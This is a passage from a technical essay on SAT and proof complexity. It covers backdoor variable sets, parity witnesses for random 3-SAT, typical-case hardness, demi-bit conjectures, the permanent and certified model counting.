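However, $2^k$ is only an upper limit, because a few values may settle a case. For the completely multiplicative sequences of the previous section, the signs at the 53 primes up to 247 form a strong backdoor, yet the Polymath hand proof did not go through all $2^{53}\approx 9\times10^{15}$ cases.

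A better measure is therefore the number of cases in a decision tree that branches on one variable at a time and stops as soon as the sub-solver can finish. Ordyniak, Schidler and Szeider explain in *Backdoor DNFs* (2021) that such a tree, if it uses $k$ variables, has between $k+1$ and $2^k$ cases. For a group of formulas about learning a parity function, their trees had only two cases. The backdoor sets they computed for the same formulas by deleting variables had 21 to 26 variables, enough for 2 million to 67 million cases.

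The smallest backdoor does not always give the shortest argument. Ordyniak and colleagues construct a family of formulas in which adding a variable to the backdoor removes nearly all the cases. The sub-solver handles *Horn* formulas, in which each clause has at most one variable that is not negated. In one of the constructed formulas, ten variables form a backdoor, but all 1,024 of their settings must be handled separately. Adding an eleventh variable reduces these to 12 cases.

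Letting the cases overlap can shorten the list further. On one group of graph-colouring formulas, lists with overlapping cases were on average about 28,000 times shorter than the trees. But a reader would then have to confirm that the list covers every setting, which is itself an unsatisfiability problem. Ordyniak and colleagues used a second SAT solver to check this.

A reader also has fewer cases to check when setting some variables splits the formula into independent pieces. *Recursive Backdoors for SAT* (2021) includes this splitting in its definition of a backdoor. If two independent pieces have ten key variables each, a reader can check them separately, which takes 2,048 cases instead of over a million.

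### How much the sub-solver does

Dilkina and colleagues also measured strong backdoors in unsatisfiable formulas, providing the evidence that the 2003 paper lacked. They ran Satz-rand repeatedly and recorded the variables it branched on while proving that no solution exists. This gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest strong backdoor. For four sets of car formulas with about 1,700 to 1,800 variables each, the averages ranged from about 3 to 12 variables. Sets this small leave at most a few thousand cases, which a person could check if the number of cases were the only difficulty.

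But those figures are for Satz's simplification routine, which tries out values and follows their consequences before committing to a guess. With plain unit propagation, which a person can follow line by line, the backdoors found for the same formulas had between about 97 and 232 variables. A stronger sub-solver makes the backdoor smaller by doing more of the reasoning itself, and the reader doesn't see that reasoning.

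With a strong enough sub-solver, a backdoor needs no variables at all. Satz settled some of the planning formulas without guessing, so the empty set was a strong backdoor for them. Williams adds in the slides *Substructure in SAT* that if P equalled NP, a single sub-solver would give every formula a backdoor of size zero. Those empty backdoors would not help anyone understand the formulas.

Rewriting a formula can change its backdoor even when the answer stays the same. Dilkina and colleagues found a strong backdoor of 44 variables for one circuit-testing formula. After a standard clean-up program rewrote the formula, the smallest strong backdoor they found had 179 variables. A different clean-up program solved the formula outright.

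One of their examples shows a backdoor at its most helpful. They generated graph-colouring problems with three colours and 500 points, in which four points were all joined to one another. In the wedding version, four guests have all quarrelled with each other and there are three tables. Twelve of the 1,500 variables record where those four sit, and they form a strong backdoor for the weakest possible sub-solver, which only detects a broken clause. A reader doesn't need to go through the 4,096 settings of those variables, because with three tables, two of the four guests would have to share one.

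Satz needed even fewer variables on these problems, about one on average. That smaller backdoor is a worse explanation than the set of 12, which identifies the four guests, because it leaves Satz to find what is wrong with the seating.

### A journey with one step too few

In *Structure and Problem Hardness*, Hoffmann, Gomes and Selman (2007) identified what the key variables stand for in planning problems they had designed for the purpose. In one, a traveller starts at a junction and has to visit two towns. The near town is one step away on one road, and the far town is 13 steps away on another. The formula encodes the claim that 14 steps are enough. This is false, because visiting the near town first takes 15 steps (one out, one back and 13 to the far town), and the other order takes longer.

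Unit propagation cannot add up a journey like this, but Hoffmann and colleagues found a strong backdoor of three variables that lets it reach the same conclusion. Number the places on the long road from 1 to 13. The variables stand for moving to place 1 at step 1, to place 3 at step 3 and to place 7 at step 7. The traveller has one step to spare, and the refutation goes as follows:

1. If the first move does not happen, steps 2 to 14 must all go outwards from the junction. Only step 1 is left for the near town, but then step 2 would start in the wrong place. The first move must therefore happen.
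2. If the second does not happen, steps 4 to 14 must all go outwards. The traveller has to return from place 1 at step 2 and visit the near town at step 3, and is again in the wrong place for the next step. The second move must happen too.
3. If the third does not happen, steps 8 to 14 must all go outwards. Returning from place 3 uses steps 4 to 6 and the near town uses step 7, so step 8 is impossible.
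4. If the third does happen, the traveller is at place 7 with seven steps left and needs eight to reach the near town.

A person can follow all of this, and it takes four cases instead of eight. The time step roughly doubles from one variable to the next because going back takes as long as going out. A far town about 2,000 steps away would need only ten variables. Still, the addition at the start is a better explanation, and it stays the same length however far away the town is.

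Hoffmann and colleagues then changed the goals. Now $n$ towns each lie one step from the junction, and the formula allows $2n-2$ steps. A person can again show by counting that this is too few, since every town takes a step out and all but the last take a step back, which makes $2n-1$. The two formulas have almost identical clauses, but this one is a form of the pigeonhole problem, with time steps as the holes, and its resolution refutations grow exponentially with $n$. It cannot have small strong backdoors for unit propagation, because checking every assignment to the variables in such a backdoor would give a short refutation. A problem can therefore have a one-line explanation but no small backdoor.

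Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether realistic problems behave the same way, using ten domains from planning competitions. They compared the length of the whole plan with the largest number of steps that any single goal would need alone. In eight domains, the solver searched less when one goal accounted for more of the plan. This measure describes a problem's structure in terms of the task, which is more useful to a person than a list of variables. In Logistics, a delivery domain of the same kind as the 12-variable example, the measure did not help explain how much the solver searched.

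### Finding a backdoor, and why there might be one

Finding a backdoor of 12 variables among 6,783 by trying every set of that size with every setting would take nearly $10^{41}$ runs of the sub-solver. Nishimura, Ragde and Szeider (2004) began the study of how much one can improve on this. For Horn formulas and for formulas with two entries per clause, finding a smallest strong backdoor is NP-complete, but their method is reasonably fast when the backdoor is small. Dilkina and colleagues proved that the task becomes both NP-hard and coNP-hard when the sub-solver also detects broken clauses. For unit propagation, they cite a result by Szeider that makes it unlikely that any method can improve on trying every set in the worst case.

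Solvers come across small backdoors anyway, because they tend to guess the variables that simplify the formula most, but they can also miss them. Dilkina and colleagues tested two-town planning formulas that, by Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis, should have a six-variable backdoor for unit propagation. The smallest backdoor they found by tracing the solver had about 1,200 variables, so finding a large backdoor doesn't show that no small one exists.

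Not all formulas have small backdoors. Williams's slides state that for random formulas with sufficiently many clauses, but still few enough to be satisfiable, the smallest backdoor almost always contains at least a fixed fraction of the variables when the sub-solver handles Horn formulas or two-entry clauses. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) suggests that practical formulas differ because people design complex systems in regular ways, and that small backdoors may even be a sign of inefficient design. If so, problems from other sources may not have them.

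Williams and colleagues introduced backdoors to explain why solvers are fast, which does not require anyone to interpret the variables or follow the sub-solver. Understanding an answer requires both. The seating and travel problems became clear only once someone knew what the variables meant and found a counting argument that replaced the cases. A person can use a backdoor to decide where to look for such an argument, as with the 12 seating variables. The 2003 measurements make it plausible that machines could often provide such clues, but they are not evidence that a short explanation usually follows.

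## Do typical problems have short witnesses where the worst ones do not?

The formulas with small backdoors came from delivery plans, circuits and car options. Nobody can exactly describe the process that produces such formulas, so nobody can prove what is true of most of them. Theorists therefore study *random 3-SAT*, a source of formulas they can describe completely. Each clause contains three different variables, picked at random from $n$, and a coin toss decides whether to negate each one. To say that most of these formulas have a property means that the share with it approaches 100% as $n$ grows.

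A lot depends on the number of clauses. Any one setting of the variables satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with $m$ clauses has on average

$$2^n\left(\tfrac78\right)^m$$

solutions. For 10,000 variables and 60,000 clauses the average is below $10^{-469}$, so such a formula almost certainly has no solution. In fact solutions disappear earlier. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2013), in *Witness of unsatisfiability for a random 3-satisfiability formula*, give an estimate from statistical physics that puts the change at 4.267 clauses per variable, or about 42,700 clauses here. At 50,000 clauses the average is still around $10^{110}$, but only because a few rare formulas have enormous numbers of solutions.

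This calculation gives good reason to believe that a formula has no solution, but it is not a witness. It uses only the number of clauses, and someone could build a formula with just as many clauses around a solution chosen in advance. In *Witnesses for non-satisfiability of dense random 3CNF formulas*, Feige, Kim and Ofek (2006) therefore still require that the verifier never accept a witness for a satisfiable formula, but they relax the usual definition by requiring witnesses to exist only for most of the formulas.

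The table shows what researchers know for 10,000 variables. It leaves out constant factors, so the last three rows give only the scale.

| Clauses | Growth | What holds for almost every formula from there on |
|---|---|---|
| 42,700 | $4.27n$ | it has no solution |
| 398,000 | $n^{1.4}$ | it has a witness of polynomial length |
| 1,000,000 | $n^{1.5}$ | a program can refute it in polynomial time |
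| 11 million | $n^2/\log n$ | it has a resolution refutation of polynomial length |

Extra clauses can only help, because a refutation of some of the clauses refutes the whole formula.

### Why resolution fails

Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that when the number of clauses per variable is constant, resolution refutations of random formulas almost always have exponential length. Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson later found a simpler argument. Any small group of clauses in a random formula has a solution, because the group contains so many different variables. A refutation must therefore have a line that depends on a large group of clauses, and in a random formula such a line contains a large share of the variables. But if a formula has a short refutation, it also has one in which every line contains fairly few variables, so these random formulas have no short refutation.

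Müller and Tzameret (2011) report in *Short Propositional Refutations for Dense Random 3CNF Formulas* that most 3CNF formulas with $n$ variables have no subexponential resolution refutations until the number of clauses gets close to $n^{1.5}$. Most SAT solvers in effect construct resolution refutations, so they cannot refute these formulas quickly.

### A witness that counts true entries

The witness that Feige and colleagues found works by parity. Here are four clauses:

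$$(a\lor b\lor c),\quad(a\lor d\lor e),\quad(b\lor d\lor f),\quad(c\lor e\lor\lnot f)$$

Making every variable true satisfies all four clauses, but no setting gives every clause an odd number of true entries. If one did, the total number of true entries would be even, because it would be the sum of four odd numbers. But each of $a$ to $e$ appears twice without negation, so it contributes two true entries or none. The variable $f$ appears once plain and once negated, so it contributes exactly one. The total is therefore odd, which is a contradiction.

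The same argument works for any group of clauses in which every variable appears an even number of times and the number of negations is odd. Feige and colleagues call such a group *inconsistent*. A solution makes at least one entry true in every clause, so each inconsistent group must contain at least one clause with exactly two true entries.

The rest of the argument shows that a solution can do this in very few clauses:

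1. In a random formula, most variables appear about as often plain as negated. Whatever the setting, then, only slightly more than half of all entries can be true, or about 1.5 per clause.
2. By chance, all three entries of a clause agree a quarter of the time, and no setting can push this share much lower. In a solution, entries that agree must all be true.
3. The clauses with three true entries therefore use up about 0.75 of the 1.5 true entries per clause. The other three quarters of the clauses share the remaining 0.75, which is just enough for one each. Almost no clause can have two.

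The verifier computes two quantities from the formula to make "almost" precise. The *imbalance* $I$ is the sum, over all variables, of the difference between the number of plain and negated appearances. No setting makes more than $(3m+I)/2$ entries true.

The other quantity comes from an $n\times n$ matrix $M$. For each pair of variables in a clause, the verifier adds $\tfrac12$ to both of the pair's cells if the variables have different signs in that clause, and subtracts $\tfrac12$ if they have the same sign. If a setting is written as a list $v$ of $+1$s and $-1$s, then $v^{T}Mv$ gains 1 for every clause with mixed entries and loses 3 for every clause whose entries all agree. A program can quickly compute $\lambda$, the largest eigenvalue of $M$, and $v^{T}Mv\le\lambda n$ for all $2^n$ settings. So in every setting, at least $(m-\lambda n)/4$ clauses have three entries that agree. Combining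 this with the imbalance shows that in a solution, at most $(I+\lambda n)/2$ clauses have exactly two true entries.

The witness itself is a list of $t$ inconsistent groups in which no clause appears more than $d$ times. A solution would need at least $t/d$ clauses with exactly two true entries to cover all the groups. If

$$\frac td>\frac{I+\lambda n}{2},$$

it cannot have that many, so the formula has no solution.

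The figure of $n^{1.4}$ comes from comparing the number of non-overlapping inconsistent groups with $I+\lambda n$. With $\beta$ clauses per variable, $I+\lambda n$ is about $n\sqrt\beta$. Inconsistent groups become plentiful once they contain about $n/\beta^2$ clauses, so $\beta n$ clauses have room for about $\beta^3$ groups that do not overlap. This number exceeds $n\sqrt\beta$ when $\beta$ exceeds $n^{0.4}$, which corresponds to $n^{1.4}$ clauses in total. For 10,000 variables, the threshold is about 40 clauses per variable, where each group has about six clauses and both quantities are roughly 63,000. Feige and colleagues could not prove that enough separate groups exist, which is one reason they let the groups overlap and track $d$.

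### Finding the list and reading it

Feige and colleagues find the groups by trying every combination of the right number of clauses. There are about $5\times10^{30}$ ways to choose six clauses from 398,000. They knew of no substantially faster way to find even one inconsistent group. The search time grows roughly exponentially with the size of a group, $n/\beta^2$, so it becomes manageable at $\beta=\sqrt n$, where groups need only a constant number of clauses. At the same density, Feige and Ofek (2007), in *Easily refutable subformulas of large random 3CNF formulas*, refute most formulas in polynomial time. Their program selects a small part of the formula and uses eigenvalues to prove that this part has no solution.

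Constant factors matter a lot in practice. Wu and colleagues tried to build these witnesses for formulas with 100 variables. Sampling groups at random succeeded with 40,000 clauses and failed with 10,000, although $100^{1.4}$ is only 631. A better search method worked above about $8n^{0.59}$ clauses per variable, which would be about 18 million clauses for 10,000 variables.

A polynomial-time method may be able to refute formulas with $n^{1.4}$ clauses without finding the groups. According to *Sparser Random 3SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem* (2013), such a method would exist if one principle behind the witness had short proofs in a suitable proof format.

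A person could not check such a witness in any case. At 398,000 clauses, and ignoring constant factors, the list has about 398,000 groups of six clauses, or 2.5 million entries with rounding. Checking them at ten seconds each would take 174 forty-hour weeks. Reading the formula would take another 28 weeks, and nobody can shorten the formula, because a random formula has no description much shorter than itself. A person can follow the general argument that any list of this kind rules out a solution, which needs reading only once, and leave the particular list to a machine. The discrepancy refutation has no comparable argument, only a reason to trust each step.

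Müller and Tzameret showed that an existing proof system can express the whole argument. Its lines can express that at least $i$ of a set of formulas are true, which resolution can't do compactly. Most formulas with at least $cn^{1.4}$ clauses, for a large enough constant $c$, have polynomial-length refutations in this system. Resolution needs exponential length for many of the same formulas, so the gap between proof systems seen with the pigeonhole formulas also appears with typical formulas.

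### Flipping one sign in a hundred

Completely random formulas are artificial. *Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation* (Guruswami, Kothari and Manohar, 2021) studies formulas between random and worst-case. An adversary writes any formula, and then each entry's sign is flipped with probability 1%. The adversary still fully controls which variables appear together.

Such *smoothed* formulas are about as easy to refute as random ones. A polynomial-time program refutes most of them once they have roughly $n^{1.5}$ clauses, and short witnesses exist from roughly $n^{1.4}$ clauses. The main step was to prove a conjecture Feige made in 2008. A graph with enough edges must contain a short cycle. Feige conjectured that, similarly, a large enough collection of triples must contain a small group in which each variable that appears does so an even number of times, even if an adversary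 picks the triples. The random flips then supply the odd number of negations. In a group of six clauses, the flips change whether the number of negations is odd or even about 15% of the time.

Guruswami and colleagues conclude that the hard cases are "islands of pathology", and that the difficulty comes from the pattern of signs rather than from which variables share a clause. The result means that hard formulas are rare among their neighbours, but this doesn't help someone who needs an answer about one of them. Flipping 1% of the signs in a million clauses changes about 30,000 entries, and a formula about a chip would no longer describe the chip.

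Their program also works with fewer clauses if it has more time. With $n^{1.5-\delta/2}$ clauses, up to logarithmic factors, it takes time $2^{O(n^\delta)}$ for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1. They report that all known efficient refutation methods fit a framework called *sum of squares*. These methods translate the clauses into polynomial equations and derive that a sum of squares is negative, which is impossible for real numbers. They cite lower bounds showing that no method in the framework can do substantially better on random formulas. Random formulas with $n^{1.4}$ clauses therefore have short witnesses, even though every polynomial-time method in the framework fails to refute them.

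### Below 398,000 clauses

Nobody knows whether most formulas with a constant number of clauses per variable have short witnesses. Wu and colleagues argue that the parity witness exists above 19 clauses per variable. Their non-rigorous calculation compares the number of two-entry clauses a solution allows with the exact minimum number of clauses that break the parity rule. That minimum is NP-hard to compute, and knowing it doesn't provide a checkable witness unless someone finds a short proof of its value. They estimate that below 19 clauses per variable, even the exact minimum would not rule out a solution.

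Feige proposed in 2002 that no polynomial-time method refutes most formulas with $cn$ clauses, however large the constant $c$. He showed that this would make several other problems hard even to approximate, such as splitting a graph's vertices into equal halves with as few edges as possible between them. The sum-of-squares lower bounds support his hypothesis. But the hypothesis is about *finding* refutations, so even if it is true, short witnesses could still exist, as they do at $n^{1.4}$ clauses.

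Ruling out short witnesses takes a stronger assumption. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (Li, Ren and Zhong, 2026) assumes that random formulas with $k$ entries per clause remain hard to refute even for a verifier that tosses coins and receives help from an all-powerful prover. Nobody has proved this assumption or Feige's hypothesis.

Such hypotheses can fail for close relatives of the problem. *Quantum 3-SAT* replaces the variables with quantum bits and the clauses with constraints on three of them at a time. *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density* (Chan and Xu, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method that runs on ordinary computers and refutes random instances with a large enough constant number of constraints per quantum bit. This disproves the quantum version of Feige's hypothesis. The method relies on quantum constraints not commuting,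 meaning that the order in which one applies them matters. Ordinary clauses do commute, and the best known polynomial-time methods for refuting them still need about $n^{1.5}$ clauses.

### Why NP and coNP do not settle the matter

Deriving typical-case hardness from the standard belief that NP and coNP differ would require a *worst-case to typical-case reduction*. Such a reduction turns any formula into a batch of questions that each look like a random draw from a fixed source, then works out the answer for the formula from the answers to the batch. With this reduction, a method that handled typical questions would handle every formula.

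Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow showed in 1993 why a reduction like this probably does not exist for NP-complete problems. Suppose the questions in the batch are NP questions, and 60% of random draws from the source have the answer yes. To convince a verifier that a formula has no solution, a prover lets the verifier run the reduction many times and supplies a witness for every yes. The prover cannot fake a yes, but it could hide one by leaving out the witness. If it did this often, noticeably fewer than 60% of the questions would come with witnesses. So the verifier can trust nearly all the answers and use them to work out that the formula has no solution.

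Every unsatisfiable formula would then have something close to a short witness, which could be checked by a verifier that uses random coin tosses and is given the 60% figure in advance. The polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan later extended the result to reductions that still work when the typical-case method fails on a small share of questions, and to questions drawn from any source that a fast program can sample.

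Both results apply only to reductions that fix all their questions in advance. A reduction that chooses each question after seeing the previous answers might still exist, but nobody has found one for an NP-complete problem. Some counting problems do have such reductions, and the next section explains the case of the permanent of a matrix. For NP, it remains possible that some unsatisfiable formulas lack short refutations while almost all formulas from every natural source have them.

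### Strings that no seed produces

Cryptographers have a candidate for a source of problems whose no-answers typically lack short witnesses. A *generator* $G$ is a fast procedure that stretches a random seed of $n$ bits into a longer string. If the seed has 1,000 bits and the output has 1,020, there are $2^{20}$ times as many 1,020-bit strings as seeds, so $G$ can produce at most about one in a million of those strings. Showing the seed is enough to prove that $G$ can produce a given string $y$, but proving that it cannot requires showing that $G(x)\neq y$ for every seed $x$.

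In 1997 Steven Rudich conjectured that for some generators, hardly any strings outside the generator's range have short witnesses showing that they are outside it. He called the outputs of such a generator *demi-bits*. *Failure of the strong feasible disjunction property* (Krajíček, 2026) states the conjecture exactly for a generator that adds a single bit to the seed, so at least half of all strings lie outside its range. A verifier reads a string and a witness, and must never accept a string the generator can produce. The conjecture says that for some $\varepsilon>0$, any verifier smaller than $s=2^{n^\varepsilon}$ can certify at most about one string in $s$.

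Rudich also proposed a specific candidate based on *subset sum*, the problem of whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. Anyone can check a subset that adds up to the total, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that no such subset exists.

If the conjecture is true, the answer to Selman and colleagues' question is no for at least one source that is easy to describe. A random string is probably outside the range, but there would be only a negligible chance that a short witness shows this.

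Li and colleagues showed that a well-behaved proof format can fail to give a short proof, for any string, that a generator cannot produce it. A string is *hard* for a generator $G$ if the format has no short proof that the string is outside the range of $G$. If a large share of strings are hard, a known lemma about sets implies that, with constant probability over a random selection of output positions, every pattern of bits at those positions appears in some hard string. Keeping only those positions of $G$'s output gives a shortened generator. A short proof that the shortened generator cannot produce some pattern would also prove that $G$ cannot produce the hard string containing it. No such proof exists, so the format has no short refutation of any pattern for the shortened generator.

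Krajíček derives another odd consequence from the demi-bit conjecture and a further hypothesis about circuit size. In strong enough proof formats, some lists of statements with no variables in common have a short proof that at least one statement is true, although no statement on the list has a comparably short proof of its own. A person could then know that a machine was right about at least one statement on a list without having a short way to confirm any particular one.

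The weight of these results depends on the conjecture, and Krajíček himself is wary of it. Researchers know essentially nothing about what large unrestricted circuits can do, so he thinks no hypothesis limiting their power should count as plausible in advance. He suggests calling such hypotheses "consistent" with present knowledge instead.

### Random formulas and practical ones

The number of clauses per variable helps predict whether a random formula has a solution, but it is a poor guide for formulas that people wrote for a purpose. The smaller discrepancy formula has about 3.5 clauses per variable, a ratio at which a random 3-SAT formula would almost surely have a solution, but it has none. The delivery plan with the 12-variable backdoor has a solution even though it has 64 clauses per variable, far above the point where random formulas stop having solutions. The comparison is rough,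 since clauses in practical formulas vary in length.

Random formulas also cannot be divided into independent pieces. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) includes a short proof of this. (The title refers to a claim about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof does not depend on that claim.) In a random formula with more than three clauses per variable, at least a third of the clauses almost surely connect any set containing between a third and two thirds of the variables to the other variables. If the formula has 42,700 clauses, more than 14,000 of them therefore connect the two halves, however the variables are split. As Williams's slides indicated, random formulas with many clauses do not have small backdoors either.

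Practical formulas often have a local reason for being unsatisfiable, like the four guests who cannot share three tables. Random formulas with a constant number of clauses per variable have no such reason, because every small group of their clauses has a solution. The resolution lower bounds depend on this property, so they are weak evidence that practical formulas lack short refutations.

Structure does not guarantee a short refutation, however. The formula stating that a generator can produce a given string is highly structured. It describes a circuit, a person can state it briefly, and the circuit's inputs (here the bits of the seed) form a strong backdoor, as they do for other circuits. Yet under the demi-bit conjecture, most such formulas have no short refutation in any format.

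## Can an exact count or a won game have a short witness?

A caterer who says that exactly 40 three-table plans keep the quarrelling guests apart claims both that at least 40 plans work and that no others do. A list of the 40 plans proves the first claim. If the count is zero, there is nothing to list, and the witness must be a refutation, a proof that no plan works. Likewise, an unsatisfiable formula has zero satisfying assignments, so if every exact count had a witness of polynomial length, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short refutation, and NP would equal coNP.

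Nobody knows whether exact counts would have short witnesses even if NP equaled coNP, because a count can be used to decide much harder questions than whether a solution exists. In 1991 Seinosuke Toda published a proof that a polynomial-time program could decide any problem in the polynomial hierarchy if it could learn the exact number of solutions of one formula of its choice. At the first level, a formula with $n$ variables is satisfiable if the count is above zero, and always true if the count is $2^n$. At higher levels, simply counting the pairs that work may not settle the claim. Suppose there are two choices of $u$ and four of $v$, and the claim is that some $u$ works with every $v$. Four pairs work if one $u$ works with all four choices of $v$ and the other with none, which makes the claim true, but four pairs also work if each $u$ works with two, which makes it false.

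Toda got around this by replacing "there is" with "an odd number". Adding random conditions removes solutions until, with a reasonable chance, exactly one is left if there were any. Whether a solution exists then becomes a question of whether a count is odd. Nested questions of this kind merge into one, because the number of $u$ that have an odd number of matching $v$ is odd exactly when the total number of matching pairs is odd. A long chain of "there is" and "for all" therefore reduces to a question about a single count. The last step builds the random choices into the formula, so that one ordinary count gives the answer with certainty.

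### Proving that a set is large

A list of $10^{20}$ solutions is too long for a person to check. Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, showed how to prove that a set is large by showing only a few of its members. The course notes *Lecture 20* (2025) explain that the prover only needs to be able to certify that a given member belongs to the set. A good seating plan needs no separate certificate, because the plan itself shows that it belongs.

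Suppose the caterer claims that at least 32 plans work, and the host suspects that only 16 or fewer do. The host sets up 64 numbered boxes and a random rule that assigns every possible plan to one of them, whether or not the plan works. For example, he can represent each plan as a string of bits and choose a random set of positions in the string. A plan gets a 1 if it has an odd number of 1s in those positions and a 0 otherwise, and a coin toss decides whether to flip this result for all plans. Repeating this six times, with new random choices each time, gives each plan six bits, which make a box number from 0 to 63. The host then picks a box at random and asks the caterer for a plan that works and belongs in that box.

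If only 16 plans work, they fill at most 16 boxes, so the caterer succeeds at most 25% of the time, however clever he is. If at least 32 work, consider any 32 of them. Each belongs in the chosen box with probability $1/64$, and any two both belong there with probability $1/64^2$. There are 496 pairs, so the chance that the box contains at least one good plan is at least

$$\frac{32}{64}-\frac{496}{64^2}\approx 0.38.$$

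One round is weak evidence, but over 1,000 rounds with fresh rules and boxes, a truthful caterer will produce a plan about 379 times or more, and an untruthful one about 250 times or fewer. A host who accepts the claim if there are at least 314 successes will be wrong less than once in 50,000 times. The caterer must have no influence over the rules or the boxes, because he would otherwise choose boxes he can fill.

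Listing 32 plans would be easier than running this test. But to test a claim of $2^{100}$ plans against $2^{99}$, the host needs only 101 notes per round instead of six, and the probabilities stay about the same. To test for a smaller difference, such as 10%, he asks for sequences of eight plans instead of single plans. Since $1.1^8\approx2.14$, the number of sequences then differs by more than a factor of two.

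### Why the same trick fails for small sets

To prove that few plans work, the caterer would have to show that most boxes are empty, which again means proving that something does not exist. The host learns nothing when the caterer fails to fill a box, because a caterer who wants the count to look small can leave it unfilled on purpose.

A rough upper limit on a formula's number of solutions is no easier to prove than an exact one. Adding 20 variables that appear in no clause multiplies the number of solutions by $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, so the new formula has at least that many solutions unless the original had none. A witness that the new formula has fewer than a million solutions would therefore prove that the original has none. Letting the checker ask random questions does not help much either, if the number of rounds is fixed in advance. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos showed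 in 1987 that if such exchanges could refute every unsatisfiable formula, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Longer exchanges, covered in the next section, can confirm exact counts.

Anyone can check that a setting breaks a clause, so one could try to prove that the *non*-solutions are numerous, but this works only when solutions make up a sizeable share of all settings. With 100 variables, a formula with a million solutions and one with two million differ in their number of non-solutions by about one part in $10^{24}$. When the share is sizeable, the host can estimate it himself by trying settings at random.

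### Typical counts and the permanent

Typical formulas turned out to be easier to refute than the worst ones, at least when they had enough clauses. But theorists know of a source of counting problems where typical problems are no easier than the worst ones.

Return to the guests who each need a different dish. Write a square table $A$ with a row for each guest and a column for each dish, with 1 where the guest can eat the dish and 0 where not. The number of ways to serve everyone is the *permanent* of the table,

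$$\operatorname{per}(A)=\sum_{\sigma}\,a_{1\sigma(1)}\,a_{2\sigma(2)}\cdots a_{n\sigma(n)},$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all ways of pairing guests with dishes. The determinant has the same terms, but half of them carry a minus sign, and the resulting cancellations allow a fast method. The permanent has no known fast method. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing it is #P-complete even when every entry is 0 or 1. Yet Hall's theorem gives a short witness whenever the permanent of such a table is zero. So "none" can be easy to prove in a family of problems where "exactly this many" is not.

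*modulating the permanent* (2014) describes a method by Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda that uses random walks to approximate, in polynomial time, the permanent of any table without negative entries. A host who doubts a rough count of the possible dinners needs no witness, because he can run the method himself. The method fails if even one entry is negative, and approximating the permanent can then be NP-hard.

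Now suppose the entries are random remainders on division by a prime $p$. Building on work by Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum, Richard Lipton showed that a program that is right about most such tables can be used to find the permanent of every table. To find the permanent of a table $M$, his method runs the program on $M+tX$ for $t=1,2,\ldots,n+1$, where $X$ is a random table. Each entry of $M+tX$ is linear in $t$ and each term of the permanent multiplies $n$ entries, so $\operatorname{per}(M+tX)$ is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n$. Its values at $n+1$ points determine it, and its value at $t=0$ is the permanent of $M$.

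Here is a case with $n=2$ and $p=11$:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad X=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\2&7\end{pmatrix}.$$

| $t$ | $M+tX$, first row | $M+tX$, second row | Permanent modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 3 | 5, 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0, 4 | 7, 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 9, 3 | 5 |

For any polynomial $f$ of degree at most 2, $f(0)=3f(1)-3f(2)+f(3)$. This gives $12-18+5=-1$, which is 10 modulo 11. The direct calculation is $1\cdot4+2\cdot3=10$.

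The three tables are related, but each one alone is uniformly random, whatever $M$ is. So if a program fails on at most one table in $3(n+1)$, it gets all $n+1$ permanents right at least two thirds of the time. Repeating the procedure with new choices of $X$ makes the answer as reliable as we like, and using several primes recovers the whole count instead of a remainder.

The same argument applies to witnesses. Suppose that all but a fraction $1/(3(n+1))$ of these random tables had short witnesses for the values of their permanents. A verifier who wanted the permanent of a particular $M$ would choose $X$ and ask for the $n+1$ values with their witnesses. The prover could supply them all at least two thirds of the time, and the verifier would never get a wrong answer, because no false value has a witness. A short exchange could then prove any exact count, including a count of zero. By the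 result of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level. So for this source, the answer to Selman and colleagues' question about typical counting problems is almost certainly no.

Other researchers later strengthened the hardness result by raising the share of tables on which the program may fail, first to a constant, then to nearly half and finally to nearly all (Ghasemi, Gross and Kopparty, 2025, *Permanental Rank versus Determinantal Rank of Random Matrices over Finite Fields*). Feige and Lund (1992), in *On the Hardness of Computing the Permanent of Random Matrices*, also proved that typical permanents are hard to compute, under assumptions that Ghasemi and colleagues describe as stronger.

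All of this needs a prime that grows with the size of the table. For a fixed odd prime such as 3, Ghasemi and colleagues write that nobody knows whether computing 99% of permanents is as hard as computing all of them. Modulo 2, the permanent is easy to compute because plus and minus are the same, so it equals the determinant. The random tables are also very different from any a caterer would write down. They are hard because algebra lets us compute the permanent of any table from the permanents of random ones. Counting problems from practice may have structure that makes them much easier.

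### Certificates for real counts

Programs that count solutions, called *model counters*, traditionally output only a number, so a reader can't tell from the output whether the count is right. People have published several wrong counts. *count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026) mentions an incorrect 1939 count of Latin squares that stood until 1948. (A Latin square of order $n$ is an $n\times n$ grid in which each of $n$ symbols appears once in every row and column.) Capelli (2019), in *Knowledge compilation languages as proof systems*, proposed what he believed to be the first proof systems for such counts, and observed that most exact counters already produced the material for a proof but didn't output it.

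That material is a circuit equivalent to the formula, built so that counting becomes arithmetic. The three-clause formula from the first section, which has ten solutions, is equivalent to

$$\big(c\land(b\lor(\lnot b\land d))\big)\;\lor\;\big(\lnot c\land((a\land\lnot d)\lor(\lnot a\land\lnot b))\big).$$

Counts multiply across an "and" because its parts never share a variable, and they add across an "or" because its parts are never true together. In the left half, three settings of $b$ and $d$ work and $a$ is free, which makes six. The right half is true either when $a$ is true and $d$ is false, with $b$ free, or when $a$ and $b$ are both false, with $d$ free, which makes four.

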